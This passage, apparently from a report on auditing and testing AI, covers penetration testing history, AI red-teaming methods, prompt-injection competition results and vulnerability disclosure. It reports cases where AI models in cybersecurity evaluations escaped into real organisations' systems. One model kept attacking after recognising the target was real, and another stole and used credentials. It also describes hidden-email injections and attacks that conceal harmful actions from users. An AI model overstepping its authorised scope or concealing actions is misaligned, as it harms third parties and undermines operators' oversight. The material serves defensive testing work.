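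Testers can also depend on a developer for their tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Free access doesn't prove that METR was lenient, and Brundage and colleagues expect developers to provide auditors with enough computing power. But the access was worth about as much as an entire level 1 audit is supposed to cost, so few non-profits could easily have paid for it. An investigator would also want to check some of the results with another company's model, in case models from the same family miss the same problems.

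Governments could avoid most of these conflicts by doing the testing themselves. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the industry, and would also prefer not to give one institution so much power over AI. The Orange Book supports the first worry, but less strongly than it seems to, because its evaluators were also slowed by years of argument over what the criteria meant, and private auditors would face similar arguments. The UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is larger than METR and Apollo Research combined, so at least one government has managed to hire specialists. A few such institutes could test the most dangerous capabilities, where secret information about weapons helps, without auditing every company's security practices.

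An oversight body could check any tester the way Rahaman and colleagues checked the scanners. It could ask a developer to prepare a copy of a model with a known weakness, such as a disabled filter or a planted response to a secret phrase, and give it to an auditor as part of a normal job. If the auditor misses the weakness, or finds it and passes the model anyway, the body has much better evidence about the auditor's work than reports could provide. The auditor shouldn't know which job is the test. Testing auditors once, before approval, isn't enough. The payment council tested scanners before approving them, and two of the four approved services in the study still certified a shop with its database open to the internet.

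## Penetration testing

Planting a weakness to see whether anyone notices it is nearly as old as penetration testing. In the early 1970s, a US Air Force "tiger team" of the kind described in James Anderson's 1972 study did this to Multics, a shared operating system that Honeywell sold.

### Breaking into Multics

Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, described work from March 1972 to June 1973. Both were Air Force officers, and Schell later argued for the Orange Book's small number of ranked classes. They did the work partly to win an argument with Honeywell, which, as Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later*, had turned down an Air Force proposal to improve Multics because it considered the system secure enough already.

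The team debugged its attack on a duplicate machine before trying it on the one at MIT, where the developers worked. The attack exploited an obsolete part of the operating system that mishandled data from users' programs. The testers could then read any file and change any part of the system, and they erased the evidence of their changes from the records of when files were last modified. Van Vleck, a developer who had written the code that scrambled users' passwords, recalls in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that the testers handed him his own password on a slip of paper at a meeting.

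They also hid a *trap door*, a secret way in, in the version of Multics that MIT was developing for Honeywell's next machine. Honeywell then unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. The testers had made it harmless, so that someone would have to change one instruction before using it. Their 1974 report contained a brief hint about the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. (Van Vleck writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in that model. Karger and Schell installed this one, so they are probably the better witnesses.)

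Honeywell's next machine checked the mishandled data in hardware, and the improved Multics received its B2 rating in 1985. In February 1974, *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974) still listed other verified problems that MIT hadn't fixed. Honeywell nevertheless issued a press release claiming that the Air Force had found some problems, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system's security. Karger and Schell call this false.

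The practice also spread outside the military. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues describe a successful attack on another large shared system. They recommend such projects partly for their educational value, and consider testing cost-effective until better designs are available.

### A modern test

NIST covers penetration testing in SP 800-115, the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). Its lists of tools are out of date, but its procedure is still a good introduction. Suppose an office hires a firm to test its mail server and the email agent connected to it.

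During planning, before anyone touches the systems, the two sides set goals, agree on rules and get management's approval. During discovery, the testers find out which machines and programs the office runs, then compare them with databases of known vulnerabilities. A person is much slower at this than an automated scanner but may spot a new or obscure flaw that the scanner misses.

In the attack phase, testers try to exploit the vulnerabilities that a scanner reports may exist, to confirm which are real. The first success often gives only limited access, so the testers return to discovery from their new position. For example, they might get into a badly protected printer, find a stored password there, and use it to log in to the mail server, even though neither the printer's poor protection nor the stored password would look very serious alone.

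Reporting runs alongside the other phases. The testers log what they do and tell the office immediately if they find something critical, such as a way to become administrator of an important system. At the end they write up each finding. A good one from this test might contain the following:

| Part of the finding | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Weakness | The mail server's administration page accepts the factory password |
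| Evidence | A named tester logged in from a listed machine on 4 March at 14:10 and opened a test mailbox |
| Consequence | Anyone on the office network could read all the mail, so the risk is high |
| Cause | Nobody checks the settings of new servers |
| Remedy | Change the password, and check every new server before use |

The cause is easy to leave out but may be the most valuable part. Changing the password fixes one server, while checking new servers also protects those the office buys later. The evidence also matters because a detailed log helps the office distinguish the tester's actions from those of a real intruder who attacked in the same week.

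Finally, the office fixes the problem and someone tests again. Scarfone and colleagues say that testers can verify a repair only by repeating the original test exactly. It takes less work to have the responsible employee sign a statement that the repair is complete, but that employee may be wrong. For the email agent, even an exact repeat would be weak evidence if done only once, because an attack on a language model can fail by chance.

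### What to tell the testers

An office can give outside testers only the addresses of its systems, which is roughly where an unknown attacker would start. It can also give them an ordinary employee's account to see what a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could do. If the same people run both tests, the one without the account should come first, because otherwise they will use inside knowledge that a stranger wouldn't have.

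The office must also decide whether to warn its technical staff. In a *covert* test, senior management knows about the attack but the staff don't, so the test shows whether they notice and how they respond. Scarfone and colleagues warn that covert testers normally use the most basic vulnerabilities that will get them in, without looking for the rest. The testers also have to work slowly to avoid notice, which makes the test more expensive.

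If an organisation mainly wants to find flaws in its systems, it usually makes sense to tell the testers a lot about how those systems work and to warn staff about the test. Testers have a few days or weeks, while a real attacker can take months to learn how a system works, and giving testers this information partly makes up for their lack of time. A covert test is better when the main doubt is how well the defenders would respond to an attack.

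### How much depends on the tester

Some of the best evidence on this comes from work described earlier. When Rahaman and colleagues had several services scan the same online shop, the best found three times as many flaws as the worst. People vary widely too. Only about one in 85 participants in Anthropic's public test of its jailbreak defence passed every level. Many of the others presumably spent little time on it, but a company that had hired a participant at random would very likely have got a report that made its defence look much stronger than it was.

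Test conditions also affect the results. To avoid damage, organisations often have testers attack a copy of a system, but Scarfone and colleagues note that the copy usually differs from the original in ways that can hide vulnerabilities. Administrators sometimes tighten a system's settings before an announced test and loosen them afterwards, so the results don't reflect how secure the system is in normal use.

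An organisation that tests every year could change firms occasionally, or ask two firms to test the same system independently. If the two firms' findings barely overlap, both have probably missed many vulnerabilities.

### Threat-led testing and CREST

Ordinary penetration testers look for any way in. In *threat-led* testing, specialists first study which attackers are likely to target the organisation, and the testers then imitate those attackers' methods. Britain tests its financial sector this way under a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* says that two regulators regularly agree on which firms to ask for a test. A firm can also request one, or the regulator can ask for one after an incident.

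Each test involves the regulator, a small control group inside the firm, a provider of threat intelligence and a provider of penetration testing. After the parties agree on the scope and hire the providers, the intelligence provider studies the threats and the testers carry out their attack. The Bank of England ends the process with a closure phase that covers repairs, a debriefing and supervision. The regulator's involvement is an advantage because a firm that runs a private test can ignore an unwelcome report.

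The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's law on the digital resilience of the financial sector (DORA) has required financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo such threat-led tests of their live systems at least every three years.

Penetration testing firms may hold accreditation from CREST, a cybersecurity industry body that assesses them against its standards and can discipline them after complaints. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CREST added an optional module in July 2026 for firms that use AI in their tests. Infosecurity Magazine later listed the first ten firms to pass it.

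This accreditation covers how a firm uses AI while testing conventional systems. Buyers could easily mistake it for evidence that the firm knows how to attack an AI model or agent. CREST lists requirements for the security testing of AI as "coming soon". Until CREST publishes them, an office that wants someone to test its email agent should ask for examples of similar work.

### Authorisation

A penetration tester does many of the same things as a criminal, and the main difference is permission. The two sides set it out in the *rules of engagement*, the written agreement on what testers may attack, how, when, and when they must stop. Scarfone and colleagues provide a template, and most of its safeguards fall under six headings:

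- *Written permission.* Management signs the agreement before testing starts. If another company owns part of the network, that company usually has to sign too, because the client can't give permission on its behalf.
- *Scope.* The agreement lists the systems that testers may attack and those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database. Before starting, the testers check public registration records to confirm that the addresses on the list really belong to the client.
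- *Isolation.* If an attack could stop a system from working or expose personal data, the testers should consider using a separate copy with invented data.
- *Monitoring.* The testers record each command, its target and the time, and the client knows which machines they are working from.
- *Stop conditions.* The agreement says what must halt the test, such as signs of a real intruder or unexpected damage, and who may restart it. Testers can also agree to stop when the next step would cause harm, since by then they have usually proved their point.
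- *An emergency contact.* Both sides name people to call, with substitutes.

The agreement protects both sides, because the office knows what it has allowed and testers can show their authorisation to a suspicious security guard. Its details matter too. The Multics trap door ended up in a product that Honeywell shipped to a customer, so modern rules would have to specify whether testers may plant something like that and who must remove it.

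Scarfone and colleagues assume that testers will read the rules and ask when something is unclear. They recommend that testers get written permission before departing from the rules. When AI models are the attackers, someone else has to do much of this for them.

### AI evaluations that reached real systems

AI developers use *capture-the-flag* exercises to measure how well their models can attack computers. The evaluators hide secret information on a machine in an imitation network, and the model tries to break in and get it. These exercises are not supposed to involve any real organisation, but on 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems.

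Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three of the company's models had entered the systems of three real organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the second such disclosure by a major AI laboratory in the same month.

| Model | Runs | Who was affected | What it did when the target looked real |
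| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target; the model took login details and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Fifteen systems that ran malicious software the model had published; one belonged to a security company, whose login details the model stole and used | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
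| An internal research model | 1 | A company whose application the model broke into after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

In all three cases, the test environment lacked a boundary between the models and the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither had checked. The instructions made the problem worse by stating that the models had no internet access and were in a simulation. This is like assuring human testers that every computer they can reach belongs to the client.

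Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Laboratories now run so many of these tests that even accidents this rare will happen, and one of the six affected 15 systems.

Several of the ordinary rules would probably have helped. The instructions put no limits on where the models could look, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would likely have kept them off the internet. If the evaluators had looked up the fictional company's name, they would have found the real website. They could also have used the domain endings that internet standards reserve for tests and examples, which no real company can register, although a capable model might recognise them and behave differently.

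Monitoring failed too. Anthropic concedes that it should have checked every internet path beforehand and watched the logs as the tests ran. It discovered the April incident only in late July, when it went looking after OpenAI's announcement. By 30 July it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third, three days after its first attempt. A laboratory can't list contacts in its test plan for companies that nobody expects to attack, but it can decide in advance who will track them down and how quickly.

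Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised wider monitoring, better tools for investigations and closer checks on its suppliers, and was discussing an outside review with METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also reports a temporary halt in AI training and organisational changes at the company.

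Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. This seems right about the start of each incident, because the models had orders to attack and false information about where they were, but it is less convincing about what happened next. A human tester who realised they had broken into a stranger's database and carried on would be in serious trouble, whatever their instructions said. Anthropic acknowledges that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, and plans more training on this.

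The newest of the three models stopped by itself, which is encouraging, but it had already broken in by then, and this was one run of one exercise. Anthropic is also cautious about reading a trend into three cases. A laboratory would be unwise to rely on the model to end a run. Software outside the model can end it as soon as the model contacts an address that isn't on the approved list, even if the model has concluded that everything is simulated.

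OpenAI's case is harder to prevent. Its test environment had a barrier, but the models got through it using a flaw that nobody knew about, so checking for open internet paths beforehand might have found nothing wrong. Evaluators therefore have to assume that isolation can fail and have a person or separate program watch for escapes. This is especially important because laboratories often switch off a model's usual safeguards in these tests to measure what it can do, which leaves containment as the main protection.

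### Letting AI carry out the test

Commercial penetration testers also use AI, but mostly for other parts of the job. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, published in March 2026, found that 47% of organisations used it for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning. A survey of 26 providers of threat-led tests, which CREST published in November, found that 81% used AI beyond experiments (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*). None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question allowed AI to carry out testing activities autonomously, though one commercial provider did.

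The sample is small, and providers may be reluctant to tell an industry body that they let AI attack clients unsupervised. Still, their caution makes sense, because a threat-led test takes place on a bank's live systems, where a mistake about scope could interrupt payments or expose customers' data. Of those surveyed, 68% put scope and operational control among their top three risks, and 62% picked autonomous testing as clearly needing the client's explicit approval.

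However, if an AI system has to wait for a person to approve each step, its attack becomes slower than the one it is supposed to imitate, and the bank's defenders have more time to notice it. A bank that detects the slower attack might not detect one that runs without pauses. CREST recommends recording such changes to the test and considering how they affect the conclusions.

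## Adversarial testing of AI models and agents

Anyone who does *AI red teaming*, the adversarial testing of AI models and of systems built on them, has to decide what counts as a successful attack before starting. A penetration tester who breaks into a mail server can prove it by opening a test mailbox, but it's harder to say what would prove a successful attack on an email agent connected to that server. An attacker might get the agent to write a misleading summary or forward a message to the wrong person without exposing any passwords or altering any software.

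Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent cases and research and found significant disagreement about what AI red teaming is and how it relates to red teaming in cybersecurity. They think AI red teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater".

### When a bad output is a security finding

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a definition that would settle many of these arguments. A tester has penetrated an AI system if they show that a realistic attacker can make it violate an *operational objective*, an outcome the system is supposed to preserve. The tester has to state in advance who the attacker is and what that attacker can reach.

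Their example is an assistant that sorts a company's security alerts. Its objective is to never downgrade or close a serious alert without an analyst's confirmation. The attacker has no account, but can publish a web page that the assistant will read when it investigates a suspicious address. If text on that page makes the assistant recommend closing a serious alert, the attacker has succeeded without stealing or altering anything. If the assistant words a summary badly, or misjudges an alert with no attacker involved, the tester has found a quality problem, not a penetration.

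A test can end in one of five verdicts:

- *Confirmed penetration*: a realistic attack makes the system violate an objective, often enough to support the claim.
- *Conditional penetration*: this happens only with certain settings, permissions or documents.
- *Behavioural susceptibility*: the attacker changes what the system does, but not in a way that violates an objective.
- *Non-security failure*: the system makes a mistake, but the tester can't show how an attacker would cause it.
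- *No observed penetration*: the attacks tried in this test failed, which doesn't establish that the system is secure in general.

The example is hypothetical, and the definition shares a weakness with the Common Criteria, since an operator that writes the objectives can get a cleaner report by writing fewer of them. For instance, an email agent whose only stated objective is to keep mail confidential can't fail for giving its user false summaries. Testers should propose objectives too, and the report should list any that the operator rejected.

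### Security testers or other experts?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cybersecurity red teaming and that the two kinds of team should merge. Security teams already have agreed ways to describe attackers, set rules of engagement and report flaws, and AI teams would otherwise have to invent their own. Security teams also adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, so they could adapt to AI too.

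Others think AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward programmes with different rules. They worry that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Many of AI's harms also have little to do with breaking into computers. A security specialist can tell whether an agent leaked a file, but usually can't tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin would work.

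*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. It offers eight lessons and five case studies but no overall success rate, so it is better evidence of what such a team finds than of how often it finds it.

In one case study, the team tested an AI application that processed videos and found an outdated component through which an attacker might be able to reach internal systems. Testing only the model would have missed this flaw, which any competent penetration tester would have looked for. In another case study, which involved no attacker, the testers played users in distress, such as someone talking about self-harm, to see whether a chatbot's replies could harm such users. Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on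 guidelines for such tests.

It seems sensible to let security testers lead wherever there is an attacker, and to have other experts judge outputs that security testers don't understand. Sinha and colleagues come close to this when they recommend consulting psychologists on psychological harm and chemists or virologists on weapons. The remaining disagreement is mostly about institutions. A separate centre for AI flaws would have had trouble with the video application, whose flaw was in ordinary software inside an AI product.

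### Planning the test

Suppose an office wants to test an agent that reads its staff's email, searches shared documents and sends replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The testers might write, "The agent must not send the contents of a private message to anyone outside the office unless the user has asked it to." This rule is much easier to test than "the agent must be secure", because two people who read the agent's log should usually agree on whether the agent broke it.

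For misuse of a chatbot, the statement also needs a point of comparison. Critics cited by Sinha and colleagues say jailbreak research often ignores whether the user could have found the same content with a web search. A breach might therefore be an answer that helps a novice substantially more than a search would.

The testers next list every channel through which an attacker's text can reach the model.

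| Channel | Who could use it |
| --- | --- |
| The chat window | The user, or someone with the user's password |
| Incoming mail and attachments | Anyone who knows the address |
| Shared documents | Colleagues, clients, or someone who has taken over their accounts |
| Web pages the agent opens | Anyone who can publish or comment on them |
| Results from other tools | The tool's supplier, or someone who has broken into it |
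| Notes the agent keeps between sessions | Anyone whose text the agent saved earlier |

The chat window may be the least important channel for an agent, though many testers begin there because it's the easiest to reach. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, held in March and April 2025, in which attacks typed directly into the conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. For attacks meant to make an agent take a forbidden action, the figures were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods, so differences in skill and effort may explain part of this large gap.

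A product's defenses can also be weaker on one input channel than on another. Microsoft's testers found a model that usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when they came through its image input. Testing only text would have made the model look much safer than it was.

The testers then decide how much the imagined attacker knows. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an automated attacker in 73% of scenarios when the attacker couldn't see the model's reasoning, and in 61% when it could. An office should normally give its testers inside information, in this case the agent's instructions and logs, as it would in an ordinary penetration test. But the test report has to include this fact, because an outsider would be less likely to succeed.

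Testers don't always need sophisticated attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as those computed from a model's internal parameters, and sometimes better. Real criminals are also more likely to try the simple ones.

### Repeating each trial

Before attacking, the testers run the same task with no hostile text. If the agent sometimes emails the wrong person even without an attack, they need to know how often, so that they don't count those mistakes as successful attacks. They then run each attack many times, with the same settings and a fresh session each time.

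In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studied how repeating attacks affected the results of its tests of *agent hijacking*, its name for prompt injection against agents. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated their attacks, according to *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers.

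This rise is smaller than it would be if every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, because two attempts would then already give an 82% chance. Some attacks probably failed nearly every time and others worked nearly every time, so repeating them helped less. A report should therefore give results for each attack goal as well as the average, because an office would care a lot if the attacks that always worked were the ones that sent out private files.

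### Judging what happened

When the breach is an action, an ordinary program can often detect it by checking the agent's log. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent used the intended tool with the right numbers and almost exactly the right text. Such a check takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it can miss a breach in an unexpected form. For example, a program that checks for one email with the whole contract attached will miss a contract pasted into two messages.

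When the breach is something the agent wrote, testers usually ask another AI model to judge it. An AI judge and a rule-based check can give different results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, reports that an AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. Neither figure is necessarily right, because the AI judge may catch successes that the rules miss or count some that didn't happen.

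A judge's small errors distort the reported success rate most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose testers make 100,000 attempts and 500 succeed, a rate of 0.5%. If the judge catches all 500 but also accepts 1% of the failures, it is right 99% of the time but adds 995 false successes. The reported rate is then about 1.5%, three times the true rate, and two-thirds of the reported successes are false.

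Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges adequate for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they used human specialists.

In the 2025 competition, AI judges first decided whether to accept each attack, and participants could appeal to experts from government institutes. Appeals correct only some errors, because participants have no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepts an attack. Testers should also check a random sample of accepted and rejected attempts by hand and publish how often they disagreed with the judge.

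### An agent that refuses

Suppose the office's testers send the agent an email with a hidden instruction to forward a confidential contract to an outside address. They try this 50 times, and each time the agent declines and warns the user about a suspicious message. Many reports would record this as a pass.

The testers then check what would have happened if the agent had complied. They temporarily replace the model with a short program that instructs the mail software to send a harmless test contract to the outside address. The mail software sends it because the agent's account has permission to email anyone, so only the model's refusal had protected the contract.

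This second test follows an advisory in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, which recommends simulating a model that complies with a forbidden request, then confirming that the rest of the system blocks the action. The advisory gives no data on how often systems fail this test, but its reasoning is sound.

The office now changes the mail software so that the agent can send messages only to addresses the user has approved. When the testers run the short program again, the software rejects the message.

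| Test | Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, 50 trials | Refused every time | This version of the model usually resists this attack | Other attacks, and a success rate of up to about 6% for this one |
| System, before the change | Contract sent | Nothing except the model's refusal protects the contract | How likely an attacker is to get past the model |
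| System, after the change | Message blocked | The agent can't send this message even if an attacker fully controls the model | Harm through approved addresses or false summaries |

The system test didn't need 50 trials, because the mail software applies the same rule every time. Its result also holds if the model changes, provided nobody changes the permissions, whereas the result of the model test might not hold after the next update.

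The five verdicts above don't fit the first half of this example well. No attack succeeded, so the closest verdict is "no observed penetration", which sounds reassuring. But the excessive permission is a serious weakness, and the testers should report it as a separate finding. They can rate it by the damage that would follow if the model failed once. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a language model which reads untrusted text can produce any output. On that assumption, the excessive permission is a more important result than the lack of a successful attack.

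Read permissions need the same test. The advisory in SC Media describes assistants that search a company's documents before answering. The search software might fetch a file that the user isn't allowed to see, and the model might then refuse to quote it. A tester who looks only at the answer will conclude that the access rules work, although the file has already reached the model.

Testing the system alone isn't enough either, because a list of approved addresses doesn't prevent leaks between clients or false summaries. Protection against harms like these depends mostly on the model's resistance to attack, so testers have to measure that resistance.

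### Reporting and retesting

A report on an AI system needs everything in an ordinary penetration test report and much more. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject descriptions such as "the model was fooled" as too vague. A useful finding would be more like "in 7 of 50 trials, an email from an outside sender caused the agent to forward a test contract to that sender". The report should also give the versions of the model and its instructions, the agent's tools and permissions, the text it read, and how the testers judged success. Without these details, the developer may be unable to reproduce the failure.

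Organising the results by control as well as by attack also helps to show what wasn't tested. If nobody tested the document search, a list of access rules with the evidence for each would have a visible gap, which a list of successful attacks would not reveal.

After a repair, testers need to repeat the attack more than once. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks from a later competition on the models those attacks had originally broken, and many failed the second time. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If an attack works half the time, it has a 50% chance of failing in a single retest even when the developer has fixed nothing, but only about a 3% chance of failing in five retests in a row.

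The testers should also try new attacks on the repaired system, since the developer may have blocked only the wording of the earlier attacks. Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair before releasing its Phi-3 models.

### Results from competitions and developers

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI, organised the 2025 competition with the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. They got every model to break every type of rule that the organisers tested.

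The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt, they got a model to break its rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, and with ten attempts the figure was close to 100% for most models. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

The later competition counted only a more dangerous outcome, in which the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final answer. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are among the authors, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which removes one obvious source of bias.

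The 44 attacks selected from those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer that tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore overestimate that model's security.

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones do much better on the same kind of test. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the company's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which attacks taken from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

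The team then built a stronger automated attacker made up of several AI agents working together. It could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of settings in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
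| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

The middle columns show how much the results depend on the attacker's capability. Gemini 4 Argon showed no failures when a weaker model attacked it, but it failed in 13 of 100 settings when the attacker was as capable as itself. A developer who wants to know how well a model will resist attacks next year should probably test it against the strongest attacker available.

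The team tested the model alone, with the defences outside it switched off, so the results don't mean that a third of attacks on Google's products would succeed. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading during a conversation about tutoring. The team chose them to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its ability to recognise something malicious. A model that would record the blood pressure may still refuse to steal a password. By the definition of Allahbakhsh and colleagues, many of these successes would count as behavioural susceptibility and only some as penetration.

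One smaller experiment did include Google's outside defences. A version of the attacker using a different model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 of 80 settings against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 attempts in each. An older automated attack succeeded in 2. The outside defences may well have helped, but the attacker, the settings and the number of attempts also changed, so it is unclear how much.

### Why two reports are hard to compare

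Even within one competition, the choice of measure changes how the results look. The table uses results from Dziemian and colleagues, and the second row is a rough calculation from their figures.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that caused a harmful action and hid it | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that caused a harmful action, hidden or not | About 2% | About 16% |
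| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Success of selected attacks that had already beaten some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Anthropic could truthfully advertise 0.5%, even though people broke its model in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini does worse in every row, so the ranking of the two models is fairly reliable, but a reader who saw only one figure from each company could easily rank them wrongly.

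The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. The organisers divided successes by all attempts, including those not submitted, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

Agents may have become safer between the two competitions, but we can't tell by how much from the success rates for hidden attacks. The 27.1% rate in the first competition is per session, and a session can include many attempts. The rate of at most 8.5% in the second is per attempt and requires concealment.

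A test can change while keeping the same name. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection describes its tests of a new model and lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round because fixed benchmarks quickly go out of date. This keeps the test useful, but it means that scores from April and August come from different tests. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified version of the AgentDojo benchmark by the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), corrected some errors in the original tasks, so results from the two versions may also differ slightly.

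Buyers who want to compare two agents can avoid most of these problems by having one team attack both in the same week, with the same goals, number of attempts and judge. They should also connect both agents to a copy of their own mail system, with the permissions they plan to grant, because no published score covers that setup.

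## Vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties

Outsiders find many of the flaws in products already on sale, without being hired to look for them. *Vulnerability disclosure* means telling the maker, the users or the public about such a flaw, and a *bug bounty* is a reward a company pays for a valid report.

People argued about disclosure long before computers. *Assurance and Sustainability* mentions an 1853 book on locksmithing that revealed the trade's secrets, on the grounds that burglars already knew them and only the locksmiths' customers didn't. The opposing worry is that publishing such secrets teaches them to burglars who don't yet know them.

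### From secrecy to deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. It privately collected reports of flaws, passed them to vendors, and usually published a warning only once a fix existed. Many system administrators found this too slow and the warnings too vague. Attackers might already be using a flaw that administrators knew nothing about, and a vendor had little reason to hurry while the flaw stayed secret.

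In 1993 some of these critics started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where people posted flaws in full, often with working attack code. Administrators could use the posts to check their own machines, and the publicity embarrassed vendors into acting, but attackers could read the list too. In 2001, after several worms had spread through Microsoft's software, a Microsoft security manager called publishing flaws this way "information anarchy". Code Red, the best known of those worms, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but many of its victims hadn't installed the fix.

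*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. In 2000 CERT/CC began to publish after 45 days by default, with or without a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software from Google and other companies, set a 90-day deadline in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's planned fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month it added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix nearly ready. Since 2021 it has also held back technical details for 30 days after a timely fix, to give users time to install it.

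Two international standards describe the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work in between, such as confirming the flaw and developing a fix. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) has been widely adopted for cases that involve several vendors. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that US civilian agencies must now have disclosure policies and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a disclosure process.

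China's rules are quite different. Since September 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists, or share them with foreign organisations other than the vendor. The ministry therefore learns about many flaws while they can still be exploited, and outsiders can't check how it uses them.

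### One report, from discovery to CVE entry

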